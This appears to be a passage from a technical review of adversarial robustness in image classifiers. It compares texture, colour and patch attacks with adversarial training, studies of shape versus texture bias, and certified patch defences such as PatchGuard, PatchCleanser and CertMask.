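| Repeated gradient steps | 12.7% | 28.6% | 21.6% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner, a gradient attack that keeps changes small | 11.5% | 12.0% | 14.5% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Texture transfer | 31–36% | 53–68% | 35–43% | 11–22% | 2–7% |
| Recolouring | 38–52% | 37–48% | 38–51% | 7–17% | 10–19% |

Transferred texture survived JPEG compression two to three times as often as the pixel attacks did. Recolouring, which adds no texture, survived even more often. Both make large changes to the image, so the size of the changes is a more likely explanation than texture.

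Adversarial training reduced the success of transferred texture by about 70% to 80%, even though the texture changes were far larger than those usually allowed in training. Recolouring succeeded about as often on the defended ResNet-152 as on the ordinary one.

These figures come from images that the attacker never adapted to the defended network, and even the ordinary ResNet-152 resisted most of them. An attacker with the defended network's gradients, or with enough queries, would surely do better. Still, the defence reduced the success of texture attacks but not colour attacks, the same pattern as in the targeted patch attacks.

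### Procedural noise against trained defences

Co and colleagues used procedural noise to test texture that stays within a small pixel norm. They applied it to two versions of Inception-ResNet v2, one with ordinary training and one with ensemble adversarial training, in which the attacked training images are made using gradients from several networks instead of only the one being trained.

| Share of correct predictions that the noise changed | Ordinary | Ensemble-trained |
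|---|---|---|
| One strong Perlin pattern | 48% | 32% |
| Any of 1,000 Gabor patterns | 76% | 66% |
| Any of 1,000 Perlin patterns | 84% | 74% |

The shares come from the reported error rates, after removing the 20.1% of images that both networks got wrong without noise. With any of 1,000 Perlin patterns, the error rate was 79.4% on the ensemble-trained network and 87.0% on the ordinary one. Ensemble training helped, but an attacker who could try many patterns still fooled the network on most images.

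The patterns that worked best on the ensemble-trained network had broader bands. For Gabor noise, the correlation between stripe spacing and error rate reached 0.90. Co and colleagues suggest that the gradient attacks used in training produce mostly fine-grained noise, which leaves the network less prepared for coarse patterns.

Feature denoising did much better in tests by Yan and colleagues, who limited the noise to about 12/255. The defended network's accuracy stayed between 63.0% and 63.4% under every kind of Perlin, Gabor, simplex and Worley noise, so the noise probably had little effect on it. An undefended Inception v3 scored 73.3% under the mildest simplex noise, about ten points higher than the defended network, but only 32.3% under the strongest Worley noise.

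The same network did worse against small patterns that other researchers had optimised with gradients on different networks. Its accuracy fell to between 42.9% and 47.9%, about as low as after the long white-box attacks. That much damage from ready-made patterns would be surprising, so this result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

Cleaning up the image did little against procedural noise. JPEG compression raised Inception v3's accuracy from 53.4% to 55.5% under Perlin noise, and from 32.3% to 34.4% under the strongest Worley noise. Reducing the number of colour levels raised accuracy under that Worley noise to 45.3%, but lowered it under harmless Gaussian noise from 78.0% to 65.8%. Smoothing filters had almost no effect on ImageNet in Yan and colleagues' tests. Co and colleagues had more success with a median filter by retraining the network with the filter in place. This lowered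 the average error rate by 13 to 17 percentage points for Perlin noise and 7 to 11 for Gabor noise.

### Outside the limit is not the same as undefended

The second premise of the argument about texture is that standard defences cover only small changes. This fairly describes what their designers train for or prove, but it does not mean that every larger change evades the defences or that every smaller one fails.

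| | The defence mostly holds | The defence often fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Small pixel norm** | Feature denoising against procedural noise | Ensemble training against the best of 1,000 Perlin patterns |
| **Large pixel norm** | Adversarial training against transferred texture and simple hue shifts | Adversarial training against patches, strokes and local recolouring |

All four combinations occur. Yan and colleagues give another example, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They allowed noise of up to about 12/255, which exceeds the 8/255 limit that RobustBench uses for this collection. An adversarially trained network still kept 85% to 86% accuracy under every procedural noise, while an undefended network's accuracy fell to between 48% and 76%.

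How much the attacker can adapt to the defended network seems to matter more than the norm. The failures in the right-hand column came from attacks with many options that the attacker tested on the defended network. The attacks on the left were less adaptable because the transferred textures came from a different network, the noise patterns were fixed in advance, and a hue shift has only a couple of settings.

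The defences did poorly against patches. But Yang et al. and Gupta et al. attacked ResNets trained with older recipes, so it is still unknown how the current RobustBench leaders would do.

### Why plain marks may work better on defended networks

Adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy, but this effect is too small to explain why the feature-denoising network is fooled by smaller patches than ResNet-50, though it has been proposed as a reason. Without an attack, the feature-denoising network labelled 61.6% of Yang and colleagues' images correctly, compared with 72.8% for ResNet-50. Images that are already mislabelled need no patch, so they lower the average patch area. If they counted as zero area on both networks, the remaining images would average 7.4% on ResNet-50 and 0.8% on the defended network, still a ninefold difference. Initial errors can't explain the STROKE results either,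 because Gupta and colleagues count a success only when the attack changes the network's original label.

A less accurate network may also have smaller margins on the images it classifies correctly, so less disruption is needed to change the label. This could explain part of the result for untargeted attacks. But smaller margins should also make targeted attacks with textured squares easier, and those became harder.

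A better explanation is that adversarial training makes a network rely less on fine surface detail and more on edges, large shapes and areas of colour. That would explain why plain rectangles became more effective while textures became less effective, why recolouring remained as effective, and why the ensemble-trained network was most sensitive to broad stripes. The evidence is indirect, since none of these tests measured which features the networks used. Repeating the rectangle attack with blurred edges would show whether sharp borders matter.

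Mathematics also gives a reason to expect trouble from training with an L-infinity limit. If a simple classifier's score is a weighted sum of pixel values, Σ w_i x_i, an attacker who may move every value by ε can lower the score by ε Σ|w_i|, while one who may change a single value by 1 can lower it by the largest |w_i|.

| Classifier | Every value moves by 0.05 | One value moves by 1 |
|---|---|---|
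| 100 weights of 0.1 | Score falls by 0.5 | Score falls by 0.1 |
| 4 weights of 0.5 | Score falls by 0.1 | Score falls by 0.5 |

Training against the first attacker favours the classifier with four large weights, which is more vulnerable to the second attacker. In a deep network, the same kind of training could make the decision depend on fewer places in the image, where a small mark would do more damage. An L2 limit does not create this preference, because both classifiers' weights have an L2 norm of 1. This account fits STROKE's finding that the L-infinity network was the easiest to fool, but it doesn't explain why the L2 network was also easier to fool than the ordinary one.

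### Training against wider sets of changes

Defenders can reply that adversarial training is not limited to changes with a small pixel norm. The inner maximum can be taken over any set of changes that a program can search, and training on a wider set should protect against more attacks.

In Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi's perceptual adversarial training, the attacker may make any change that keeps the image within a set perceptual distance of the original, measured by LPIPS. They tested the trained networks against several attacks not used in training, including spatial distortion and recolouring. When an image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every attack, accuracy was more than double that of the next best method. This is good evidence that training can protect against unfamiliar changes.

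Their attacks did not include patches. LPIPS averages over all positions, so a small patch can look very different from what it covers and still add little to the score. A perceptual limit might therefore allow some patches, but only a test would show whether the training attack finds them often enough for the network to learn from them.

A defender can also train against a list of attack types, S₁ to S_K, and use whichever does the most damage to each image:

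min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_k max_{δ ∈ S_k} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Each attack type needs its own search, so the computation grows with the number of types. Xie and colleagues used about 6,700 processor-hours to train a ResNet-152 against one type. Five types of similar difficulty would take about 33,000, or nearly 11 days on the same 128 processors. Choosing one type at random for each batch would avoid the extra computation, but the network would train on each type less often. Co and colleagues consider training against every kind of attack too computationally demanding for ImageNet and recommend making networks less sensitive to small changes in general.

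Recent results suggest that protection against one pixel norm still carries over poorly to others, even in the leading networks. *Auto-ART* (2026) examined ten networks from the top of RobustBench's L-infinity ranking for CIFAR-10 and reported an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 percentage points.

These defences also reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel found that the 30 ImageNet networks on RobustBench were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the same architectures with normal training. The largest gap was 20.5 points, while one defended network was slightly more accurate than its normally trained counterpart. Newer defended networks have higher absolute accuracy, averaging 77.4% for those published in 2024. These figures are for defences against small changes measured by a single norm, and defending against a wider set of changes could reduce accuracy further.

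The set of attacks used in training can also be too wide. If a patch may cover a small bird completely, training penalises the network for not answering "bird" when no bird is visible, and the network can reduce its loss only by guessing from the background. To avoid this, the designer has to limit where patches may go or how much of the object they may hide, but an attacker can ignore those limits.

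## Do classifiers rely on texture?

The argument about texture also depends on the premise that image classifiers rely heavily on texture. This can mean that a classifier needs texture, so that it makes more errors when texture is removed, or that texture sways it, so that adding the texture of another class changes the label. An attacker who pastes textures onto a picture benefits only if added texture sways the classifier, whether or not the classifier needs texture to recognise ordinary photographs. Experiments on this premise disagree partly because some measure need and others measure sway.

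### The cue-conflict experiment

Yang and colleagues took the premise that classifiers rely on texture from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). Geirhos and colleagues made pictures whose shape and texture belong to different classes, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They used style transfer to combine 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds with 48 photographs of textures, from 16 everyday categories, into 1,280 test pictures. They used only source photographs that four ordinary ImageNet networks classified correctly. The networks and ten people then labelled the test pictures.

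The score is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either source:

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

Here n_s is the number of pictures given the shape's label and n_t the number given the texture's label. In 80 of the pictures, shape and texture came from the same category, so only the other 1,200 count as conflicts. If a network gave 200 of these the shape's label, 600 the texture's label and 400 some other label, its shape bias would be 200 out of 800, or 25%, because the 400 are left out of the calculation.

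| | Shape answers | Texture answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

ResNet-50 classified an image of a cat with elephant skin as "Indian elephant" with a probability of 63.9%, and none of its top three labels was a kind of cat.

The formula discards pictures that receive neither label. These made up between 27% and 44% of the pictures when *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) repeated the test on six networks. "Texture" is also a broad term here. For man-made objects, Geirhos and colleagues used photographs of many objects crowded together, such as bottles side by side, so some of their textures consist of small repeated shapes.

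### Stylized ImageNet and BagNets

Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether the bias comes from the networks' design or from their training pictures. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which keeps the large shapes but makes the surface pattern useless for telling classes apart. A ResNet-50 trained only on these pictures, called Stylized ImageNet, had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for the same architecture trained on ordinary photographs. The architecture can therefore learn to use shape. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, also found that convolutional networks learn shape at least as easily as texture when the two conflict in the training pictures. After training on ordinary ImageNet, however, networks with every design and training objective they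 tried still classified mostly by texture.

The 81% may be somewhat too high, because the training and test pictures were both made with style transfer. Geirhos and colleagues used two different style-transfer methods to reduce this problem, but *Robustifying Deep Vision Models Through Shape Sensitization* (2022) still describes the measure as biased towards networks trained on style-transferred pictures.

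A network can do well on ImageNet without any knowledge of an object's overall shape. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* introduced BagNets, variants of ResNet-50 that classify a picture from small pieces. The network computes 2,048 features h for each piece x_p, turns them into a score for each class c with a set of weights w_c, and averages the scores over all M positions:

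z_c = (1/M) Σ_p w_c · h(x_p)

Because this is a plain average, the arrangement of the pieces does not affect the label. The table gives Geirhos and colleagues' measurements of top-5 accuracy, the share of pictures whose correct label is among the five most likely. They trained and tested each network on the same collection.

| Network | Width of each piece | ImageNet | Stylized ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
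| ResNet-50 | No such limit | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |

Pieces 33 pixels wide, about 2% of the picture's area, are nearly enough to classify ordinary ImageNet images but not the repainted versions. Local detail is therefore sufficient for most ImageNet photographs, but it is not always texture. Brendel and Bethge found that the pieces contributing most to each class included small shapes, such as flamingos' beaks and typewriter keys, and, for the tench, a fish, the fingers of the angler holding it.

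Brendel and Bethge also tested whether ordinary networks add up evidence as a BagNet does. They blanked out squares of a picture, first one at a time and then all together, and compared the sum of the individual effects with the joint effect. In a BagNet the two are equal if the squares are far enough apart. In VGG-16 they were close for squares more than about 30 pixels apart, while deeper networks combined distant regions more. A network that adds up local evidence is easy to attack with patches, because evidence for "sandwich" in one corner counts in full even if the rest of the picture shows a leopard. PatchGuard, a defence against patches, also uses small pieces, but does so to limit how many of them a patch can reach.

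### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues raise three objections to the cue-conflict experiment:

1. The textures carry colour and pieces of outline as well as surface pattern.
2. Style transfer also covers the background, so evidence for the texture's class fills the picture, while the shape appears only once.
3. People answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's outline, which may have steered them towards shape.

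A control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues gives some support to the objection about the background. When they filled an object's silhouette with texture and left the background white, the networks' texture bias was weaker. The researchers warn that these pictures are harder to interpret because shape and texture are less clearly separated in them.

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time, rather than making cues compete, and measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept. They used 50 photographs from each of 16 categories. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid and shuffling the squares. A 3 by 3 grid disrupted overall shape, and a 6 by 6 grid, with squares about 37 pixels wide, disrupted local shape. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but mostly preserves strong edges. Twenty people took the same test.

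| Share of original accuracy kept | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP, trained to match pictures with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

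Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape and have no built-in texture bias. The drop in accuracy to 28% is good evidence against a simple version of the texture premise. A 37-pixel square of leopard fur still shows fur after shuffling, so a network that needed only texture should have kept most of its accuracy.

The gap between 80% and 28% is less informative because the two treatments differ in strength. By the paper's measures, the filter leaves about 52% of the original texture score, while the 6 by 6 shuffle leaves about 18% of the shape score. A stronger filter might have done much more damage. Shuffling also creates false edges where the squares meet, and these could mislead a network that has no trouble with missing shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They add that some modern training methods alter pictures in ways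 that resemble the shuffling, which may have helped the newer networks.

How much a network needs texture also depends on what it classifies. In the same tests, networks trained on aerial and satellite pictures lost a lot of accuracy when the filter removed texture, and networks trained on medical images depended more on colour. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (Sawada, Iwata and Okuda, 2026) still treats texture bias as well documented. It compares an ordinary ResNeXt-50 with one whose filters sample pixels further apart, a change meant to favour shape. The altered network was 3.1 percentage points more accurate on sketches but 26.5 points less accurate on dog breeds. But it did just as well on a collection of texture photographs, so it may do worse on dogs because it misses small details such as facial features rather than because it ignores texture.

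### Testing shape and texture separately

Kim and colleagues also criticise cue conflict, but they think Burgert and colleagues do not fully account for low-level texture cues. They object that style transfer does not control how much of each cue survives. In one picture, elephant skin makes a keyboard's shape unrecognisable. They also object that shape bias, as a ratio, does not show how well a network recognises either cue. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20% right.

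They also object to limiting the possible answers to a few categories. When convolutional networks can choose only among the test categories, they give the shape's label to 20% of the cue-conflict pictures and the texture's label to 30%. With all of ImageNet's labels available, these figures fall to 4% and 21%. A targeted attacker faces the harder, unrestricted case, because the target label has to score higher than every other label the classifier can give.

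Kim and colleagues' own benchmark shows the network either a shape or a texture, never both in conflict. It has 6,000 pictures in 20 classes, half with a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses, and half with a distinctive texture, such as brain coral. For each picture i, they find the position r_i of the correct label in the network's full ranking, and then average the inverse over N pictures:

sensitivity = (1/N) Σ_i 1/r_i

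If the correct label ranked first, second and hundredth on three pictures, the sensitivity would be (1 + 0.5 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.50. Texture preference is texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities.

An ordinary ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49 on this benchmark, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict pictures. The 0.49 suggests that it can use shape and texture about equally well when each appears alone. But that figure depends on the choice of classes, and a network with no preference when the cues appear separately could still follow texture when they conflict.

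For attacks, the accuracy on texture alone matters more than the ratio. On average, the convolutional networks in the study ranked the correct label first for 63% of the texture pictures and 46% of the shape pictures. For classes with a distinctive surface, then, texture without an outline is often enough to produce the label. However, these textures fill the whole picture, while a patch appears alongside the original object, which also influences the label.

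Among networks with the same architecture but different training, those that were more accurate on ordinary ImageNet were also more sensitive to both shape and texture. Better networks therefore don't necessarily stop responding to texture as they learn to use shape.

### Why need and sway can differ

A calculation shows how a classifier can fail one test and pass the other. Suppose two classifiers give each class one score for shape and one for texture. A photograph of a leopard scores 4 for leopard shape, 4 for leopard texture, and zero for both sandwich shape and sandwich texture. A patch in the background adds 9 points of sandwich texture. One classifier adds each class's shape and texture scores, and the other uses the lower of the two.

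| | Adds the scores | Uses the lower score |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched photograph | Leopard 8, sandwich 0 | Leopard 4, sandwich 0 |
| Leopard texture removed | Leopard 4, sandwich 0 | Leopard 0, sandwich 0 |
| Sandwich texture added | Leopard 8, sandwich 9 | Leopard 4, sandwich 0 |

The classifier that adds scores can recognise the leopard without texture, but the patch changes its label. The one that uses the lower score needs texture to recognise the leopard, but the patch doesn't affect it because nothing in the picture is shaped like a sandwich. Real networks are more complicated, but Brendel and Bethge's masking test suggests that VGG-16 is closer to the classifier that adds scores.

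Burgert and colleagues measured how much classifiers depend on texture, so their results do not rule out texture attacks. They point out that when cues conflict, a classifier may follow one because it is conspicuous, even if the classifier depends more on other cues in ordinary pictures. This is a sound objection to using cue conflict to measure dependence, but an attacker can add whatever cue is most conspicuous.

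The cue-conflict experiment measures how much texture sways a classifier's decision, but under conditions that favour texture. It replaces the object's texture and covers the background with the new one, while a typical texture attack leaves about 90% or more of the image unchanged.

Yang and colleagues also made their patches by matching Gram matrices, so the patches mix surface pattern with colour and outlines, as the textures in the experiment do. The experiment therefore gives a good reason to expect such patches to work, but it can't show that the surface pattern is what fools the classifier.

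### The attack on a shape-trained network

Yang and colleagues predicted that a shape-based network would be the best defence, and tested this by attacking one that Geirhos and colleagues had trained on Stylized ImageNet. The untargeted rows show accuracy before and after the attack, and the targeted rows show how often the network gave the target label.

| Textured squares | Shape-trained network | Area | Queries | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Area | Queries |
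|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, 4% each | 73.7% → 0.5% | 5.19% | 1,242 | 72.8% → 0.3% | 5.06% | 1,137 |
| Untargeted, probably 2% each | 73.7% → 0.2% | 3.17% | 1,031 | 72.8% → 0.3% | 3.10% | 983 |
| Targeted, 2% each | 96.3% | 8.36% | 17,443 | 97.6% | 7.80% | 15,728 |
| Targeted, 4% each | 100% | 10.31% | 9,229 | 99.7% | 9.97% | 8,643 |
| Targeted, 10% each | 100% | 15.52% | 3,822 | 100% | 15.36% | 3,747 |

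The paper's text gives the accuracy before the attack as 77.7% instead of 73.7%, but this doesn't affect the outcome. In all five settings, the attack needed more area and more queries on the shape-trained network, but the increases were at most 7% in area and 11% in queries. If the attack depended on texture bias, and this network had little of it, the difference should have been much larger.

However, the network may have had as much texture bias as an ordinary one. Geirhos and colleagues trained three versions of ResNet-50 with stylised pictures, and Yang and colleagues do not say which one they attacked.

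| Training | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Stylised pictures only | 60.2% |
| Stylised and ordinary pictures | 74.6% |
| Both, then ordinary pictures alone | 76.7% |
| Ordinary pictures only, for comparison | 76.1% |

The version with a shape bias of 81% was trained only on stylised pictures. Its accuracy is 60.2%, whereas Yang and colleagues measured 73.7% for their target. Sampling error on 1,000 pictures is only about 1.4 percentage points, which is too small to explain the difference. Yang and colleagues call their target "Shape-Network", a name similar to "Shape-ResNet", which Geirhos and colleagues gave to the version that finished its training on ordinary pictures.

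Chen and colleagues (not the DevoPatch team) report that this last stage of training, on ordinary ImageNet, made a stylised-only network texture-biased again. It then gave the texture's label in 79.7% of its counted answers, about as often as an ordinary ResNet-50. If Yang and colleagues attacked a network like this, its failure is expected under the texture premise. The attack needs repeating on the stylised-only version, preferably with targeted patches, because plain colours are enough for untargeted attacks.

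Even if the network trained only on stylised images misclassified images containing the patches, that would not show whether classifiers rely on texture, because the small shapes in the patches might also affect a shape-based classifier.

### Transformers and models trained without class labels

*Robustifying Deep Vision Models Through Shape Sensitization* reports earlier findings that vision transformers are less texture-biased than convolutional networks. Burgert and colleagues found a smaller difference. When they disrupted local shape, their ViT kept 64% of its accuracy and a ResNet-50 with modern training kept 62%. Much of the apparent advantage of transformers may therefore come from training.

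A transformer's design also affects how sensitive it is to shape. Kim and colleagues found that Swin and CMT were more sensitive to shape than the basic ViT. Swin computes attention within small windows that shift from layer to layer, and CMT combines attention with convolution. They also tested large models that learn from captions (OpenCLIP) or from pictures without labels (DINOv2). Every version of these models showed a statistically significant preference for shape on their benchmark, but the cue-conflict pictures gave no clear result for OpenCLIP.

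CLIP's results were the closest to people's in Burgert and colleagues' tests. But those tests removed cues, so they do not show whether a pasted texture would affect CLIP less than it would affect other models.

The available attack results suggest that a transformer architecture gives only modest protection. In the label-only tests with large patches, PatchAttack's targeted success rate was about ten percentage points lower on ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-152.

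### Shape bias and resistance to attack

Geirhos and colleagues proposed that shape-based networks are more robust in general because noise and bad weather disturb an object's surface more than its outline, but their results only partly support this. On a standard set of 15 kinds of image corruption, the ordinary ResNet-50 had an error score of 76.7. Training on stylised and ordinary pictures together reduced it to 69.3, but the stylised-only network, which had the strong shape bias, had an error score of 77.3. Its lower accuracy on clean pictures probably explains part of that poor result, but the improvement from mixed training may come from more varied pictures rather than shape bias.

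*Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) calls the link between shape bias and robustness "only a hypothesis" and cites work that found no clear causal relationship.

There is more evidence of a link for attacks that make small pixel changes. *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020) reports that a ResNet-50 trained on both stylised and ordinary pictures resisted a gradient attack better than one trained on ordinary pictures alone. The attack apparently took only three steps, so a longer one might have removed the advantage.

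*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) compared 118 networks on 106 benchmarks, most of which measure similarity to human or animal vision, and attacked the same networks using AutoAttack with changes of at most 1/255. Average similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robustness, and average similarity to human behaviour at most 7%. Benchmarks on texture and shape, including cue conflict, were among the strongest predictors of robustness, and networks that gave more shape answers tended to be more robust. Adversarial training could produce this correlation if it increases both robustness and shape bias.

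Chen and colleagues found that adversarial training does increase both. Averaged over three architectures, adversarially trained networks gave the shape's label in 67% of their counted answers, compared with 25% for ordinary ones. Tests without style transfer also suggested this. Among pictures that both versions of ResNet-50 had originally classified correctly, the adversarially trained one recognised 22% from silhouettes and the ordinary one 4%. The adversarially trained network did worse on pictures cut into squares and shuffled, scoring 34% compared with the ordinary network's 58%. This partly fits the earlier results for textured patches, which needed more area and queries on an adversarially trained network in targeted attacks but slightly less of both in untargeted ones. However, Kim and colleagues found no significant change in preference across 12 adversarially trained networks on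 their benchmark. Their test includes pictures that a network would get wrong anyway, and adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy, which may explain some of the disagreement.

Hoak and colleagues did not test patches, and a stronger shape bias may not help against them. Chen and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50, which gave 70% shape answers, was trained with an L2 limit of 3.0. Gupta and colleagues' coloured strokes fooled a ResNet-50 trained with the same limit more easily than they fooled an ordinary one. Strokes have edges and can cut across an object's outline, so they could more easily mislead a network that depends more on shape.

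## Defences built for patches and for repeated queries

Adversarially trained networks rely more on shape, yet patches and strokes still fool them easily. Engineers have therefore built defences that do not depend on a limit to how far a pixel value may change. Some try to find the patch and remove it. Others guarantee the correct label if the attacker alters only one small region. A third group tries to stop the attacker's search by detecting or restricting queries.

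### Smoothing out the patch

Local gradient smoothing targets the abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels that many patches contain. The "gradient" in its name is the size of those changes, not the gradient of the loss. He, Ma and colleagues explain in *DorPatch* that the defence smooths regions with such changes before the picture reaches the classifier. This should work best on patches optimised with loss gradients, which often look like dense, high-contrast specks. Animal fur has gentler transitions, and a defence that removed it from patches would also remove it from pictures of real animals.

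Yang and colleagues ran their targeted texture attack on a ResNet-50 with this defence, allowing up to ten squares, each covering 4% of the image. The attack produced the target label on 97.5% of images, compared with 99.7% without the defence. The average area covered rose from 10.0% to 13.3% of the image, a little under one extra square. The attacker didn't need to know about the smoothing, because every query passed through it and the search kept whatever still worked. Yang and colleagues did not test single-colour patches, but these would give the defence little to smooth because they have no abrupt changes except at the border.

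Smoothing also lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, because real objects have sharp edges too. He and colleagues add that an attacker with the network's weights can defeat the defence by including the smoothing step when making the patch.

Newer defences of this kind locate the patch, remove it and fill the gap. Dutta and Zhang list some that find the patch with a segmentation network or by looking for unusually irregular pixel values, and some that fill the gap with a diffusion model. Most rely on the patch being a single conspicuous region, and Dutta and Zhang evaded several of these defences with white-box patches that blend into the image. None of the defences has a proof of robustness.

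### Training on patched images

Adversarial training can use patches instead of small changes, but finding a harmful position and harmful contents for every training picture takes a lot of computation. He and colleagues mention a faster version that replaces this search with an average over random alterations, but a network trained on average patches may not resist the worst ones.

Cosgrove and colleagues found that training networks on patch attacks gave only limited protection against black-box attacks that choose the patch's position. On PASCAL3D+ and a set of traffic signs, networks that recognise an object from the arrangement of its parts did much better without any such training. This suggests that the ability to recognise partly hidden objects matters more than training on attacks. The leading certified defences also depend on this ability.

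### PatchGuard

PatchGuard is a certified defence that combines small receptive fields with masking. A feature's receptive field is the piece of the picture that can affect it. In a ResNet-50, the final features depend on almost the whole picture, so one patch can alter all of them. PatchGuard uses networks such as BagNet, whose features each depend on a small piece. If the pieces are r pixels wide and their centres are s pixels apart, a patch p pixels wide can reach at most

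⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉

features along each side, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For BagNet-17, r is 17 and s is 8. A 32-pixel patch, which covers 2% of the picture, therefore reaches at most 6 by 6 features out of 26 by 26, or about 5% of them.

Those few features could still have very large scores. PatchGuard therefore finds the window of features that contributes most to each class, removes it if the contribution is suspiciously large, and adds up the rest. If a patch provides overwhelming evidence for "sandwich", for example, this step removes that evidence. For a labelled test picture, a program can calculate the worst effect a patch could have at each position after this masking. The picture is certified if the correct label still has the highest score at every position.

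PatchGuard lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures because small pieces hold less information and the masking sometimes removes genuine evidence. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) reports that the BagNet version of PatchGuard, when set up for a 2% patch, labels 54.6% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly and certifies 26.0%. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) also shows PatchGuard's ordinary accuracy falling as the defender prepares for larger patches. The method in that paper certifies only that the correct label stays among the k most likely, which is useful for a service that lists five labels but lets an attacker change the top one.

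### PatchCleanser

Xiang and colleagues avoid small receptive fields by masking the picture itself, so their defence works with any classifier. They slide a blank square across the picture and classify each masked copy. The squares are large and close enough together that at least one of them hides the whole patch, wherever it is. The program then proceeds as follows:

1. If all the masked copies get the same label, return it.
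2. Otherwise, take each copy whose label is in the minority, and apply every mask again on top of the first.
3. If all the doubly masked versions of that copy agree with its label, return that label.
4. If no minority label passes this test, return the majority label.

For example, suppose three masks, A, B and C, are enough, and the network classifies a clean leopard picture as "leopard" under every possible pair of them. An attacker adds a patch that only mask B hides completely. Whenever B is in place, the network's input is the same as it would be for the clean picture, so its output must be "leopard". In the table, the attacker succeeds whenever B is absent.

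| | Mask A | Mask B | Mask C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mask only | Sandwich | Leopard | Sandwich |
| Added to mask A | Sandwich | Leopard | Sandwich |
| Added to mask B | Leopard | Leopard | Leopard |
| Added to mask C | Sandwich | Leopard | Sandwich |

"Leopard" is in the minority in the first row, so the program tests the copy with mask B, finds three matching answers and returns "leopard".

The attacker has no better option. "Sandwich" can't be unanimous in the first round, because mask B always gives "leopard". If the attacker makes "sandwich" a minority label, it fails the second round, because adding B again gives "leopard". "Sandwich" can't win as the majority label either, because "leopard" would then be in the minority and would pass the second round first. So if a clean picture gets the correct label under every pair of masks, no single patch that fits under a mask can change the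 program's answer, whether the patch contains fur, plain grey or anything else.

Certified accuracy is the share of labelled test pictures that pass this check. An operator can't use it to tell whether a particular user's picture is safe, because the correct label is unknown and the picture may already contain a patch. If all the first-round labels agree on such a picture, one must have come from a copy without the patch, so the patch did not decide the label, but the network may still be wrong. *MRCert* (2026) addresses how to certify pictures after deployment, including ones that already contain a patch.

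The size of the masks depends on how many the defender can afford. For a picture n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k masks along each side, the distance between neighbouring masks is s and the width of each is m:

s = ⌈(n − p + 1)/k⌉

m = p + s − 1

With n at 224, p at 32 and k at 6, the 36 masks are 64 pixels wide and placed at 33-pixel intervals. Each hides 8% of the picture, four times the area of the patch. Certifying one picture requires classifying 666 versions, one for each single mask and each pair. Ordinary use takes less computation because the 36 single-mask versions of a clean picture usually all get the same label. Even so, Xiang and colleagues measured 672 milliseconds per picture on a vision transformer, compared with 44 for PatchGuard. Using fewer, larger masks cut the time to 79 milliseconds but lowered the certified accuracy from 62.2% to 44.3%. *PatchCURE* (2023)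 adapts the procedure so that it can also mask features part-way through the network.

### The best certified results

The table gives ImageNet accuracy against one square patch placed anywhere in the image. The "clean" column is for defences set up for a 2% patch.

| Defence | Clean | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard, BagNet | 54.6% | 32.3% | 26.0% | 19.7% |
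| PatchCleanser, ResNet | 81.6% | 58.4% | 53.0% | 50.0% |
| PatchCleanser, ViT-B/16 | 83.9% | 66.4% | 62.1% | 59.0% |
| CertMask, ViT-B/16 | 84.5% | 77.6% | 75.5% | 74.0% |

PatchCleanser lowers the transformer's accuracy on unattacked images by less than one percentage point from the 84.8% it scores without a defence. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends certification to pictures with several labels, still treats PatchCleanser as the best defence for single-label pictures.

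*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest figures. Its defence uses a single round in which at least six masks hide the patch. If the labels disagree and one label appears exactly six times, the defence returns that label. Otherwise it returns the majority label. The paper also lists MSGreedyCutout, an earlier defence for transformers, with 82.4% clean and 64.9% certified accuracy against a 2% patch.

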